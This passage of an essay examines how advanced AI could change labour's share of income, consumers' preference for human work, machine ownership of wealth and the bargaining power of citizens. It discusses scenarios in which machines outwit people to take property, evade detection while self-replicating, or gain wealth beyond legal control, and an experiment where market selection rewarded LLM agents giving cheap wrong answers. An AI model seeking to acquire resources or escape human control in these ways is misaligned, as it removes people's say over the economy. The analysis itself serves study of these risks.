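From the first row to the last, people get ten times as many machine-made goods, but one more unit becomes worth about 8,000 times less to them. By the last row they have almost all the satisfaction such goods can give, so the goods cost next to nothing and nearly all spending goes to human work, which has stayed scarce.

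Restrepo's upper limit on the labour share does not apply here, because no amount of computing power can supply a human singer to someone who wants one. Trammell thinks economic models tend to leave out this possibility because they combine all output. In such models, labour keeps a high share only if making machines also requires people. In his example, machines can build more machines without human help, which makes the labour share rise sooner.

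### New things for machines to make

Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero. His main reason is that the formula holds the range of machine-made goods fixed. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000, who might have expected singing to take over the economy because people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, while a song would still need a singer. But people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace, and spending on singers stayed negligible.

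To represent this, he replaces the 10 with a number N that grows as people or machines invent new goods:

u = N(1 − e^−K/N) + (1 − e^−L).

Suppose L is still 1 and K and N are both 10. Labour then gets 9 percent of income. If K rises to 100 without any new inventions, the labour share rises to 99 percent. But if inventions raise N to 100 as well, the labour share falls to about 1 percent. Under this formula, the result depends almost entirely on whether invention keeps up with production, and highly capable AI would speed up both.

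Trammell's other example is soft drinks. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of US soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today. Its maker could limit the supply and many people loved the brand, but other firms kept inventing drinks that people liked about as much. He thinks being human would protect workers about as much as the brand protected Coke. The comparison may slightly understate that protection, since one soda can replace another more easily than a robot can replace a friend. He accepts that people might never pay more to watch robots play football than to watch Lionel Messi.

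The history of computing offers some evidence on both sides. The number of transistors in the world has grown perhaps a trillionfold, but Patel cites the economist Chad Jones's finding that computing's share of the economy has been falling. People found new uses for transistors, but not fast enough to offset the fall in price. But Patel also says that renting an H100, a chip widely used for AI, costs more now than it did three years ago, even though better chips exist. The increase could mean that AI keeps creating new uses for computing, but it could also reflect a shortage of chips, and three years is a short time.

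Trammell also points out that much human work takes up the customer's time. An hour with a human guide can't be spent on anything else, and the alternatives keep improving. Suppose an hour with a person always gives 1 unit of satisfaction, while an hour with machines gives N(1 − e^−K), which rises with N and K. With N = 2 and K = 1, the machine hour gives about 1.26 units, so people would prefer it even if the human hour were free. He thinks most passengers will eventually feel this way about taxi drivers. The same reasoning applies to human-made meals, which use up appetite, and furniture, which uses up space.

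This argument depends on human company getting no better while machines improve. Technology could also improve time with people, as amplifiers improved concerts, but Trammell expects it to improve the robot alternatives at least as much. That may be true of entertainment, but it is less clear for a patient who wants someone to sit with her.

Finally, human work would have to compete with everything else that stays scarce, such as natural beaches and old master paintings, and with things people never tire of buying. In a lawsuit or an arms race, the aim is often to have more than the other side, so spending can continue however cheap lawyers and weapons become. Some rich people may compete over the size of their fortunes, and a few people who never stop accumulating capital could in principle come to own nearly all of it and push the labour share towards zero. Any one of these would be enough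 to overturn the result in the table.

### How much of the economy is relational

Imas says that in rich countries spending and jobs will move towards relational work, and that labour will therefore remain a substantial part of the economy. He does not say that the labour share will rise or even stay where it is, though the table might suggest that he does. He is less hopeful about poorer countries that make standardised goods for rich ones.

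In a comment under the essay, Trammell objected that billionaires' spending today may be a poor guide to how ordinary people will spend once they are equally rich, because machines will by then offer things that billionaires cannot yet buy. He argued that rich people have spent more than poor people on human-made luxuries since the Dark Ages, yet people now spend close to nothing on human performers, despite being hundreds of times richer than people were then.

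Imas replied that performers are the wrong group to look at. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 percent of US GDP, but he also counts education, care and hospitality as relational, and puts employment across these categories at nearly 50 million in the United States. A doctor might leave all paperwork and analysis to machines and still belong to the relational sector if patients would pay more to hear the diagnosis from her. Imas also argued that rich people today still lean towards human services, even though they can choose from a vast range of mass-produced goods that medieval lords didn't have. He called the question of how broadly to define the relational category the crux of their disagreement. Trammell granted that spending on relational goods may have grown a lot if medicine and coffee count as partly relational. But he still thought that billionaires' spending today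 reveals little about the future, because new machine-made goods could draw people away from human services.

Imas and Trammell both cite the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. But as the country became richer, labour's share of income fell, because new technology made production more capital-intensive. The household finding supports Imas's claim about tastes, but the aggregate trend seems to favour Trammell.

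The wide definition makes the relational sector large, but most of those 50 million people have their jobs at least partly because no machine could do the work. Estimating how many would keep their jobs if machines could do it requires data on how much more customers would pay for a human than for a machine offering the same service. Imas says that hardly anyone has collected such data.

Even a strong preference for human work might leave the labour share well below its present level. In the economy of 100 people and 100 units of output, people consumed 40 units and invested 60. If machines build the machines, none of the investment goes to wages. If everyone also spends half of their consumption on human work, and that work needs no equipment, wages come to 20 units, or 20 percent of income. Half of those wages come from workers buying one another's services and half from the owners of capital.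 Workers spend their remaining 10 units on machine-made goods. Patel similarly says that money leaks out of the human economy, because people buy from machines and machines do not pay for a human barista. The 90 people without capital would decide how 18 units are spent, compared with 54 when the labour share was 60 percent. Those 18 units are still a substantial amount, but they would depend on what the owners like to buy.

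### What buyers do with their own money

The economist Daniel Susskind describes three limits that might leave people with paid work even if machines could do everything better. General equilibrium limits come from comparative advantage. Preference limits arise where people prefer a human to do the work. They may find something beautiful because a person made it, admire a human achievement, or want someone who can feel what they feel. Moral limits arise where people think a human ought to do the work.

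Chess is his best example of a preference limit. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, but the game has become more popular. Few people earn a living from chess, however, and it is unlike most goods, which people buy for the product itself rather than to watch others compete.

People often say they prefer human-made work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), a survey about creative work, 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for something made by a human. Labels also affect how people rate quality and value. Columbia Business School describes experiments in which participants valued art less when it was labelled as AI-made, but did not value a human piece more highly when nobody mentioned AI. MIT Sloan reports a related study in which knowing the source improved people's opinion of human-made content without lowering their opinion of AI-made content.

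Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether people would give up more money or time to read a story they thought a human had written. They gave 654 Americans the first half of a short story written by GPT-4. Half believed that a well-known author had written it, and the other half knew that it came from an AI. The researchers then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus participants would give up, and how many minutes they would spend typing, to read the ending. The AI label clearly lowered ratings of the story's quality, but the average payment differed by only 0.2 cents and the average typing time by 0.04 minutes. About 37 percent said they would pay more for human writing, but the label made almost no difference to their offers either.

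The stakes were small, and people who have read half a story may want the ending whoever wrote it. Participants also decided in private, whereas some people may buy human-made things partly to be seen doing so. But *Creative destruction* (2026), a market experiment with games designed by people and by AI, found a similar result. Buyers were willing to pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know who had made them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The difference could easily be due to chance. The AI's games were apparently better, and knowing that no human had been involved did not put buyers off.

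The art prints may be different because people pay extra for a human mainly when they get something of their own, such as a unique object or someone's attention, whereas anyone can read a copy of a story or play a copy of a game. If so, the premium may do little for novelists and game designers but could still help potters and nurses. The art market seems to fit this explanation. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), only 15 percent of galleries in one survey had received questions about AI art from collectors, and even those collectors often did not buy any. By contrast, Goldberg and Lam studied an online image marketplace and concluded that AI-generated images are substitutes for human ones, as reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business. However, nobody in these studies bought nursing or teaching, where most of the jobs are.

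People may also pay less for work that is only partly automated. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, participants valued a work less if they knew that AI had helped, even when it had only assisted a human artist. Patients might react the same way to Imas's doctor, who leaves everything but the conversation to machines. Or they might not mind, since the conversation is what they want from her.

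### When buyers cannot tell the difference

A preference for human work affects what people buy only if they can tell which work is human. Suppose a customer would pay $100 for a handmade bowl and $40 for an identical one made by a machine. If half of the bowls sold as handmade are fakes, and she cannot tell which, a bowl is worth $70 to her on average. If potters need $80 a bowl to cover their costs, they will stop making them, and every bowl still sold as handmade will be a fake. Once customers realise this, they will pay only $40, even though they want handmade bowls as much as before.

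Sellers could pay someone to certify that a person did the work, and Imas expects this to become a job. Certification would probably work better for an expensive painting than for a $5 greetings card, because the cost of checking is a larger part of a small price. Certificates could also help sell AI-designed goods. In the experiments in *Enhancing the authenticity of AI-designed souvenirs*, people saw AI-designed souvenirs as less authentic, but verification and a limited time to buy made them more willing to purchase one.

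A customer in a café can see whether a person is serving her, at least until robots pass for people. It is much harder to tell whether a therapist who works by text message or a tutor on a video call is human, and Imas expects the human element to matter most in services like these.

A planned experiment, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), should help separate the value buyers place on who made a work from the value they place on the work itself. The researchers will look for pictures and haikus that people cannot identify as human or AI work. They will then tell bidders truthfully who made each item, give each bidder £12, and auction prints of the pictures and mugs with the haikus on them. If bidders pay more for the human items, the difference will be hard to explain by anything visible in the work.

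### Whether the taste will last

The people in these experiments grew up when humans made nearly all art and gave nearly all care. Younger people may feel differently, and there is little evidence about them. Abel and Johnson found no significant difference by age in how people responded to the AI label. But their participants in 2024 were adults, with an average age of about 46, and none could have had an AI tutor as a small child. Comparing these adults by age cannot tell us much about people who will grow up with AI tutors.

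Susskind doubts that many people have lexicographic preferences for human work, meaning that they would choose a human however much better the machine became. A patient might prefer a human doctor when the machine is slightly more accurate, but change her mind when it makes a tenth as many mistakes. He also suggests that people may come to admire work because a machine made it. Companies that sell machine services would have a reason to encourage this. But human attention may seem more precious as it becomes rarer, as handmade furniture did after factories made furniture cheap. I don't think anyone can yet say which effect will be larger.

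### Work that people think a human ought to do

Moral limits could last longer than tastes, depending on the reason behind them. Some people want a human judge because they think humans make fewer mistakes or explain themselves better. Their objection disappears if a machine does both better. Others think that only a person can answer for sending someone to prison, or that the accused is owed a hearing from another human being. That objection remains however good machines become, though Susskind expects people who hold it to find it harder to maintain as human judges' decisions fall further short of machines' decisions.

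A moral limit also needs someone to enforce it. A customer who prefers a human barista can pay for one, but a defendant usually can't choose the judge. Keeping human judges therefore depends on the law, which in turn depends on how people vote and whether officials obey it. A court could also comply by having a judge sign whatever a machine recommends, which would keep the judge employed but defeat most of the purpose of having one.

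Few people work as judges or decide when soldiers may fire, so moral limits on automating these jobs would probably have little effect on the labour share. They may matter more for people's influence. If a state were legally required to use human judges and officers and they refused to act, it could not lawfully imprison anyone or use force. Relational work could give many people an income without giving them this kind of power. If every café worker went on strike, customers would miss them, but automated power stations and factories would keep running.

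## Whether AI systems could become buyers and owners

In the economy of 100 people, people always directed all 100 units of output because they owned the machines. If AI systems could own and spend wealth, people might direct fewer units, and redistributing wealth among people would not reverse that.

Standard economics rules out AI buyers and owners by definition. It treats people as agents, who consume, work and have preferences, and machines as objects that firms buy to help make something a person will eventually want. Fuel for a delivery van, for example, counts as a cost of serving customers rather than as the van's consumption. The economist Anton Korinek argues in the Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* that this view keeps people from seeing the influence machines already have over companies and over their own users. *Artificially Intelligent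 Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek 2018) instead describes people and machines in the same terms.

### People and machines in the same terms

His model calls both of them entities. An entity of type i, where i is h for humans or m for machines, absorbs resources, supplies services and multiplies. Absorption is Korinek's term for the resources an entity uses to maintain, improve or multiply itself. People absorb food and housing, and computers absorb electricity and spare parts. The number of entities changes according to

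N_i′ = G_i · N_i,

where N_i is the number now, N_i′ is the number in the next period, and G_i is a growth factor that depends on how much each entity absorbs. If G_m is 1.05, there will be 5 percent more machines next period. If machines get less than their upkeep requires, G_m is below 1 and their number shrinks.

Together, people and machines absorb everything the economy produces:

X_h + X_m = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T).

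Here X_h and X_m are total human and machine absorption, L_h and L_m are the work each group supplies, and A_h and A_m measure how productive that work is. T is a factor in fixed supply, such as land.

An entity needs no wishes or feelings to fit this description. That makes the model very general, but it also means that absorbing resources is different from deciding how to use them. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) uses horses as one example. Horses absorbed resources, such as oats, without owning them. Horses and people depended on each other for centuries, until tractors made horses useless on farms and their numbers collapsed.

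Korinek also divided US spending for 2018 this way. He counted $13.9 trillion of consumption as human absorption, $3.6 trillion of investment as machine absorption, and $3.5 trillion of government spending as shared. He thinks this understates the machines' share, because firms record much of what AI uses as running costs rather than investment. But investment in the national accounts includes new houses, and people own the machines that the rest pays for. The $3.6 trillion is therefore a poor measure of how much of the economy has stopped serving people.

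### From competition to symbiosis

The absorption frontier in Korinek's *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) shows every combination of numbers of humans and machines that an economy could sustain. Korinek works out a simple case in which people and machines do the same kind of work, and a few made-up numbers illustrate it.

Suppose there are 100 plots of land, and output is the square root of land times work. Each person does one unit of work and needs one unit of output to live. Without machines, the land supports 100 people, since √(100 × 100) = 100. Now suppose there are also machines that each do as much work as a person and need one unit of output for upkeep. The land still supports only 100 people and machines combined, so every machine takes the place of a person.

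The result changes if a machine does six times as much work as a person for the same upkeep. People who owned all the land would add machines until one more would produce less than its upkeep, which happens at 120 machines. The economy would then produce 300 units, leaving 180 for people after the machines' upkeep. In Korinek's terms, these machines are symbiotic. With this formula, machines become symbiotic once each does more than twice as much work as a person for the same upkeep.

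| Who owns the land | People | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with no machines in use | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| People | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| People and machines, half each | 129 | 331 | 460 |
| Machines | 0 | 600 | 600 |

The table assumes that people and machines both use any spare income to increase their numbers. Richer human populations have not done this recently, so the column for people is better read as the number of people the economy could support. If the population stayed at 100 and people owned all the land, each person would have about 1.7 units instead of 1.

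When people own all the land and use 120 machines, they receive 180 units, of which 30 are wages and 150 are rent. Each person's wage is a sixth of a unit, far below what it takes to live. Korinek suggests one could call these machines "emancipated but broke". They receive everything their work earns, but that just covers their upkeep because they own no land.

Output is highest in the last row, where there are no people. Korinek uses this case to reject the common belief that an economy needs human customers. If machines produce for other machines, there is no shortage of demand.

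### The race for land

Restrepo's guarantee that total wages would not fall assumed that land and energy were not scarce. In Korinek's model, which assumes scarcity, machines can pay more for land as they become more productive, while human work adds less and less. If people own all the land in the model's example, their wage falls from a sixth of a unit to a sixtieth when machines do 60 times as much work as a person, though their rents keep rising.

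Korinek concludes that human wages and the human population both shrink towards zero in the long run unless at least one of three conditions holds: people keep all the property, machines have no use for the land and other scarce inputs that go into what people consume, or machines need something that only human work can provide. Property looks like the condition that matters most, because highly capable AI would probably remove the need for human work, and data centres already use land and electricity that people could use for other things.

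Machines that start with some property could accumulate more by being more productive or more patient than people. They could also take property by outwitting or overpowering people. A computer virus already uses electricity and processing time without anyone's consent.

Korinek lists three policies for this situation:

- A subsistence income would give every person enough to live on, and better technology might reduce the amount needed.
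- A human reservation would give people restricted property rights, for example to land that they could live on or rent out but could not sell to machines.
- Governments could steer technological progress, perhaps towards machines that need less land or that work with people instead of replacing them.

A fixed cash income would be the weakest protection in a competition for land, because it would buy less food as land prices rose. Reserving land for people avoids that problem but keeps the land in a less productive use, so abolishing the reservation would become more profitable as machines improved.

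### Whether an economy could lose its customers

In *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), Scott Alexander imagines how people might drop out of an economy without anyone intending it. A company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program, each time to raise profits. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, and its customers become trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing without serving any people.

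Alexander himself sees a difficulty. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones had to sell to those companies, and someone had to fund each one. However many funds own one another, tracing ownership back should eventually lead to people, whom he calls the "stockholders of last resort".

He thinks the chain could still break by accident. Suppose one company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. If a tonne of steel makes a robot that yields 1.1 tonnes before it wears out, the pair can grow by 10 percent a round without any other customer, unlike a speculative bubble, which bursts when outsiders stop paying. If the robot yields only 0.9 tonnes, the companies shrink unless an outsider keeps paying. But if the companies are growing, their shareholders could take the extra tenth of a tonne as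 a dividend, so the loop would operate independently of human preferences only if the shareholders were unable or unwilling to collect.

Errors could also build up along a chain of companies. Alexander imagines a hundred layers between a mining company and the people it is supposed to serve, each departing slightly from the purpose of the layer below. If each layer kept 99 percent of the purpose passed to it, about 37 percent of the original would be left. But real customers complain and stop paying, which corrects some of these errors, and nobody knows how many would remain.

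*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh 2025), a survey for economists, describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some mutant machines copy themselves faster than the others, and the market cannot perfectly tell them apart. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants spread until machines make only machines and human consumption falls to zero. AI is a factor of production in this model, so the result does not depend on machines having property rights. It does depend on the mutants staying hard to detect, and investors would have a strong reason to inspect a factory that had delivered nothing for years.

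Alexander did not expect an ascended economy to come about. He thought superintelligent AI would probably transform the world before there was time to build one.

### The argument from saving

Machines might also end up with most of the wealth without any accident, because they save more. This argument from selection has four premises:

1. Some holders of wealth consume a smaller part of it than others do, and reinvest the rest.
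2. Their returns are at least as high as everyone else's.
3. They, or successors with the same habits, keep this up for a very long time.
4. No tax, law or theft takes away what they gain.

If all four hold, the savers end up with nearly all wealth, however little they start with.

Suppose people hold 99 percent of wealth and machine-run funds hold 1 percent. All wealth earns 10 percent a year, compounded continuously. People consume 3 percent of theirs each year and the funds consume nothing, so human wealth grows at 7 percent and the funds' wealth at 10. After t years, the ratio of human wealth to the funds' wealth is

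99 × e^(−0.03t).

After 100 years the ratio is about 4.9, and people hold 83 percent of the total. After 200 years it is about 0.25, and they hold 20 percent.

People would still be far richer than before, since their wealth would have grown more than a thousandfold in the first century. They would be disempowered only in relative terms, unless the funds outbid them for land.

The table shows what happens when one or two of the assumptions change.

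| Assumption | Human share after 100 years | Human share after 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 83% | 20% |
| People consume 1% of their wealth | 97% | 93% |
| The funds earn 12% and people earn 10% | 40% | 0.4% |
| All returns fall to 4%, and people still consume 3% of their wealth | 83% | 20% |
| All returns fall to 4%, and people consume 30% of their returns | 97% | 90% |
| Government taxes the funds' wealth at 3% a year | 99% | 99% |

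Lower returns slow the growth of people's wealth as much as the funds', so they help people only if people respond by consuming a smaller share of their wealth. In his interview with Patel, Imas predicted nearly the opposite. He expected returns to fall once people had enough machine-made goods, and the rich to consume more because investing paid less. That would benefit anyone whose work the rich bought, but it would also speed up the shift of wealth towards whoever did not consume.

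Higher returns could make the process much faster. If returns rose to 100 percent a year and people consumed 30 percent of them, the funds would own half of all wealth after about 15 years. At the returns in the original example, this would take about 153 years, and lawmakers would very likely change the tax law in that time. A 3 percent tax would stop the process, even if the government wasted the revenue.

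The premise that the savers never change their habits is also doubtful. Human fortunes tend to get broken up when heirs squander them or foundations spend them. Patel thinks longer lives, or trusts that reliably kept to their founders' aim of accumulating wealth, could stop this. An AI system could in principle keep the same goals forever. For now, though, AI companies replace their models every few months, and a new model may not have the same goals as the old one.

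### Who would be doing the saving

Who owns the funds matters for people, even though it doesn't change the arithmetic. If an AI system owned a fund outright, its goals would determine what the money was for. It might also consume, meaning that it would spend money on things it valued for their own sake. Alexander suggests that a rich donor might set up an automated charity for mathematical research. The charity would buy computing power much as a collector buys paintings, and if it held 0.1 percent of the money, it would direct about 0.1 percent of the economy. Imas sees no reason for independent AI systems to want to deal with humans, so their spending would probably do little for human wages. He also points out that how much they appeared to consume would depend entirely on the accounting.

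An AI system that manages money for people is in a different position, because its beneficiaries still own the fund. If they can withdraw money or replace the manager, its refusal to consume doesn't harm them, since they can let the fund grow and spend the proceeds later. But if the fund's rules forbade withdrawals for 200 years, they would be beneficiaries in name only.

Korinek sees large technology companies as an early example of artificial agents, according to the Darden School of Business. They use more and more resources to maintain and improve themselves (technology companies spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018), and their shareholders have little control over them. That is true of small shareholders, who cannot make a company pay a dividend. But they can sell their shares and buy a car, so the wealth still serves them, which it would not if the company owned itself.

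Some people want to accumulate wealth for its own sake. Patel gave Mark Zuckerberg as an example of someone who could turn his Meta shares into income and spend it, but would rather have the company build more data centres. Imas replied that few people want unlimited wealth for its own sake. He thought rich people have mostly wanted admiration, and many eventually paid for things like libraries. Trammell thought that a few exceptions would be enough, and that some people have other reasons to keep accumulating wealth, such as winning political or religious influence or creating as many happy beings as possible.

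This possibility seems the most plausible of the three, since it needs no change in the law and such people may already exist. Human preferences would still direct production, but only those of very few people. A ban on AI ownership would not affect this outcome.

### Experiments with trading agents

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents behave when they have something like money. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put six agents at a time into a simulated world for 25 days. The agents ran on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day, and had to stop when its energy ran out. The agents could talk, vote and give one another energy, but nobody told them to trade.

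In a trial world with no productive work, the agents sent 83 messages and transferred nothing. In 12 worlds where they could earn energy by solving cybersecurity problems, they made 86 transfers, though in two of those worlds they made none. Many of the transfers kept another agent going when it was about to run out of energy. In half of the 12 worlds, an elected agent decided who got the work, and agents there made three deals trading votes for access to work. They made no such deals in the worlds where the election winner didn't control who got the work.

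Removing an instruction to survive made little difference to how often agents rescued one another. But when the researchers changed the rules so that running out of energy no longer mattered, transfers fell from 41 to 1 across four worlds, while the agents kept competing for work. The agents' use of energy seems to have depended on what it let them do, and nothing here shows that they wanted to accumulate it for its own sake. The models had also learned from human writing about trade and elections, so these results may partly reflect human habits.

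Selection can act on agents that don't want anything. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents, all copies of the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their standing instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The researchers replaced each agent that went bankrupt with one whose instructions were an altered copy of a profitable agent's. The agents had no information about payments or bankruptcy.

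Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in a market that fined wrong answers, but fell from 37 to 10 percent in one that charged agents for every token they wrote. Agents with instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" spent less and survived, but they skipped the working they needed to answer correctly. In a comparison group with random replacement, accuracy rose to 67 percent, a change that could be due to chance, so the fall under token charges was not just a side effect of rewriting the instructions.

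In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, competition produced something no customer would want, because the market paid for wrong answers. Real buyers often check what they get, but Pilgrim and colleagues reply that in some fields buyers cannot check or do not bother. They also cite the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who calls evolvable AI "domesticated, not feral". That description fits their experiment, since people wrote the payment rules and could have changed them.

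Extreme thrift can also be self-defeating. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), small language models copied themselves within a computing budget, and those that needed less computing to develop could have more offspring. When the researchers selected for speed alone, a mutant that had destroyed its genes and barely trained its model became the parent in 99 of 100 draws. Its offspring could not copy themselves, and the population died out in the next generation. An investment fund that cut every cost might fail similarly. Selection therefore favours spending little only while the saver stays productive.

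### What the law allows

Under present law, AI systems are property and cannot own anything themselves. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that explicitly deny AI legal personhood, which is the capacity to own things, make contracts and go to court.

Hadfield and Koh explain why lawmakers might want to grant AI agents legal personhood. An agent told to make a million dollars may sign contracts or cause damage that its user could not have foreseen, and courts are reluctant to hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control. One solution is to register every agent to a person or company that must answer for everything the agent does. Another is to treat agents like corporations, which can sue and be sued. An agent would then need its own assets so that a court could seize them if the agent lost a case.

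AI ownership could therefore begin as a way to protect people who deal with AI, rather than as a right granted for the AI's sake. Letting an agent hold a deposit that it can lose is much more limited than letting it invest a fortune. But a law that let agents hold assets without limiting the amount would remove one of the main obstacles to the argument from saving.

Bans on AI personhood do not stop a company from letting an AI system make all its decisions, as long as people remain the legal owners. They also do not stop software from controlling wealth without legal title. Alexander describes a ride-hailing program that takes payment in Bitcoin, keeps a small cut, and uses it to pay anyone who supplies the computing power it runs on. The program would keep running even if a government arrested the programmer.

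Such a program would have more difficulty acquiring land. Land can't be moved, owners usually have to register it, and police can remove whoever occupies it. The same is largely true of power stations. So the law is easiest to enforce for the scarce resources that matter most in Korinek's model, provided that people still control the courts and the police.

### Taxing the winners

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what it would take to stop selection from working against people. The competitors are mostly uploads, human minds copied into computers. Some hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs because this is more efficient, until perhaps nothing conscious is left. Others stay conscious but give up friendship, games and art for constant work. Minds that keep such pleasures are less productive, and competition pushes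 them aside.

Bostrom writes that the losers of such a competition may run out of resources and die out, or may survive in the same numbers while their share of wealth shrinks. He thinks the second outcome would still be a disaster because the winners would use up resources, including those in space, that could have supported worthwhile lives. But he accepts that robots with property and no feelings could be good for everyone else if they increased total wealth enough. By this standard, the original savings example is mixed, because people lose most of their share over 200 years but end up with far more wealth than they started with.

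He proposes taxing the activities that crowd out worthwhile lives and subsidising those lives, or restricting what the winners may own. He doubts private charity would be enough. Many people might want human-like minds to exist in the distant future, but each would notice that her own donation made almost no difference and spend the money on something else.

As with the capital tax, a country that acted alone would fall behind its rivals. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could sustain the policy. A singleton could be a world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code. His conclusion seems too strong for a country that only wants to keep what it has. In the savings example, a country could tax its machine-run funds and let the rest of the world grow faster, and its people would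 keep their land and grow richer. They would lose out only if richer rivals could buy the land, take it by force or pressure the government into dropping the tax.

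## Why states serve the people they need

Taxes on capital, limits on what AI systems may own, and laws requiring human judges would all need a government willing to enforce them. Many governments do a good deal for their citizens today. If they do so partly because they need their citizens' work, taxes and obedience, AI could give them less reason to continue.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues make this point about states as part of a wider argument, which has six claims.

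| Claim | Type |
|---|---|
| 1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will. | Empirical |
| 2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, and partly because they depend on human work and thought. | Empirical, about causes |
| 3. If they come to depend less on people, people will have less influence of both kinds, and outcomes may drift away from what people want. | Prediction |
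| 4. Where they already reward harmful results, AI systems may be better than people at earning those rewards. | Prediction |
| 5. Problems in one of them can make the others worse. | Empirical |
| 6. If all of them drift far enough, people will probably lose control over resources and decisions, and perhaps the means to survive. This would be an existential catastrophe. | Prediction and value judgement |

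The fifth claim is the easiest to support. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence public policy and attitudes to smoking. There is a little experimental evidence for the fourth claim, since the simulated market that charged AI agents for every token favoured those that gave wrong answers cheaply. The sixth claim is partly a judgement about what matters.

The prediction that outcomes will drift from human preferences depends heavily on how much institutions now serve people because they need them. Suppose a government does ten things for its people, nine to win votes and one because it needs healthy workers. If it stopped needing workers, people would lose little, provided their votes still counted. They would lose a great deal if it did nine of the ten because it needed workers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may matter more than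 elections, but they offer no estimate. States are a good source of evidence because some have needed their people much less than others.

### Taxes, soldiers and officials

Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more inclusive and responsive largely because they relied on their people for work, taxes and military service. Historians of early modern England and France have made a similar argument about parliaments. Kings needed taxes, and the people who paid them demanded a say in return.

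The need for soldiers may have had similar effects much earlier. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites research by MacInnes and colleagues on competition between states. Because bronze was scarce, only a small elite could have bronze weapons and chariots, and this elite dominated the battlefield and society. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and once mass infantry could beat the chariots, power became less centralised and economic inequality fell.

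Soldiers and police also limit what a government can do. If it badly mistreats their families, they might overthrow it or let others do so. They can also refuse particular orders. Officials have some discretion over how they apply the law, and tax collection relies on most people paying without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services.

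But being needed does not always bring power. Plantation owners in the American South needed the people they enslaved, and used violence to control them rather than giving them the vote. Rulers who need an obedient population may also try to make it obedient. Agustina Paglayan, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite on public education, links the origins of state schooling to violence and indoctrination. People gain influence from a ruler's need only if they can refuse to cooperate and forcing them would be worse for the ruler than giving way.

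### When a strike stops working

A simple bargaining example shows how AI could change this. Suppose workers demand a concession that would cost the elite 30 units of output. If the elite refuses, they will call a general strike, which has a 70 percent chance of succeeding. A successful strike would destroy 60 units of output, and a failed one would do no damage. The elite's expected loss from refusing is

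0.7 × 60 = 42.

This is more than 30, so the elite concedes. Now suppose AI runs most of the farms, ports and power stations, and a successful strike would destroy only 5 units. The expected loss is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, which is less than 30, so the elite refuses.

The elite would refuse to concede long before the damage fell to 5. It concedes only if a successful strike would destroy more than about 43 units (30/0.7), so AI would need to prevent less than a third of the original 60 units of damage. Better surveillance could have the same effect by making strikes less likely to succeed. If the damage stayed at 60, the elite would refuse once the chance of success fell below half.

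Workers could ask for less. The largest concession the elite would make falls from 42 units to 3.5, so workers might still win a small pay rise. But some demands, such as a fair election, are harder for a government to grant in part than a pay rise.

The example treats the elite as a single actor that cares only about its own losses. Real elites have factions, and many of their members care about other people. Growth could also make giving up 30 units a much smaller sacrifice for the elite. If output rose twelvefold, mild goodwill might be enough to persuade them to do it. People would then get what they wanted, but they would have no way to insist on it if that goodwill ended.

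The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use a similar model to explain why European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century. An elite facing unrest can promise to spend more on the poor, but the poor have reason to doubt the promise because the elite can break it once the unrest ends. Giving them the vote is more credible because it gives them power over future decisions. On this account, the poor used a temporary threat of unrest to gain a lasting right. It is unclear whether that right would last if AI meant the threat could never return.

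### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think that powerful actors, such as states and large companies, look after ordinary people because those people bring in money as workers and taxpayers, and because they affect who stays in power, through votes or the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for what happens when AI brings in the money instead and powerful actors lose their incentive to invest in people.

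They use schools as an example. Most parents would probably want a human teacher even if machines taught better. But a state now recovers some of a school's cost in taxes when the pupils grow up and work. If the pupils will never have jobs, this financial reason to fund schools disappears, however much parents value the teachers.

The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries with valuable resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies. Drago and Laine compare a state that lives on AI income to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from resources such as oil and little from taxing its citizens. A rentier state has less reason to make its people productive because it doesn't rely on them for income.

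Rentier states can differ enormously. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, show this by comparing Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014, and both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who would rule them for decades took power.

| | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 |
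|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

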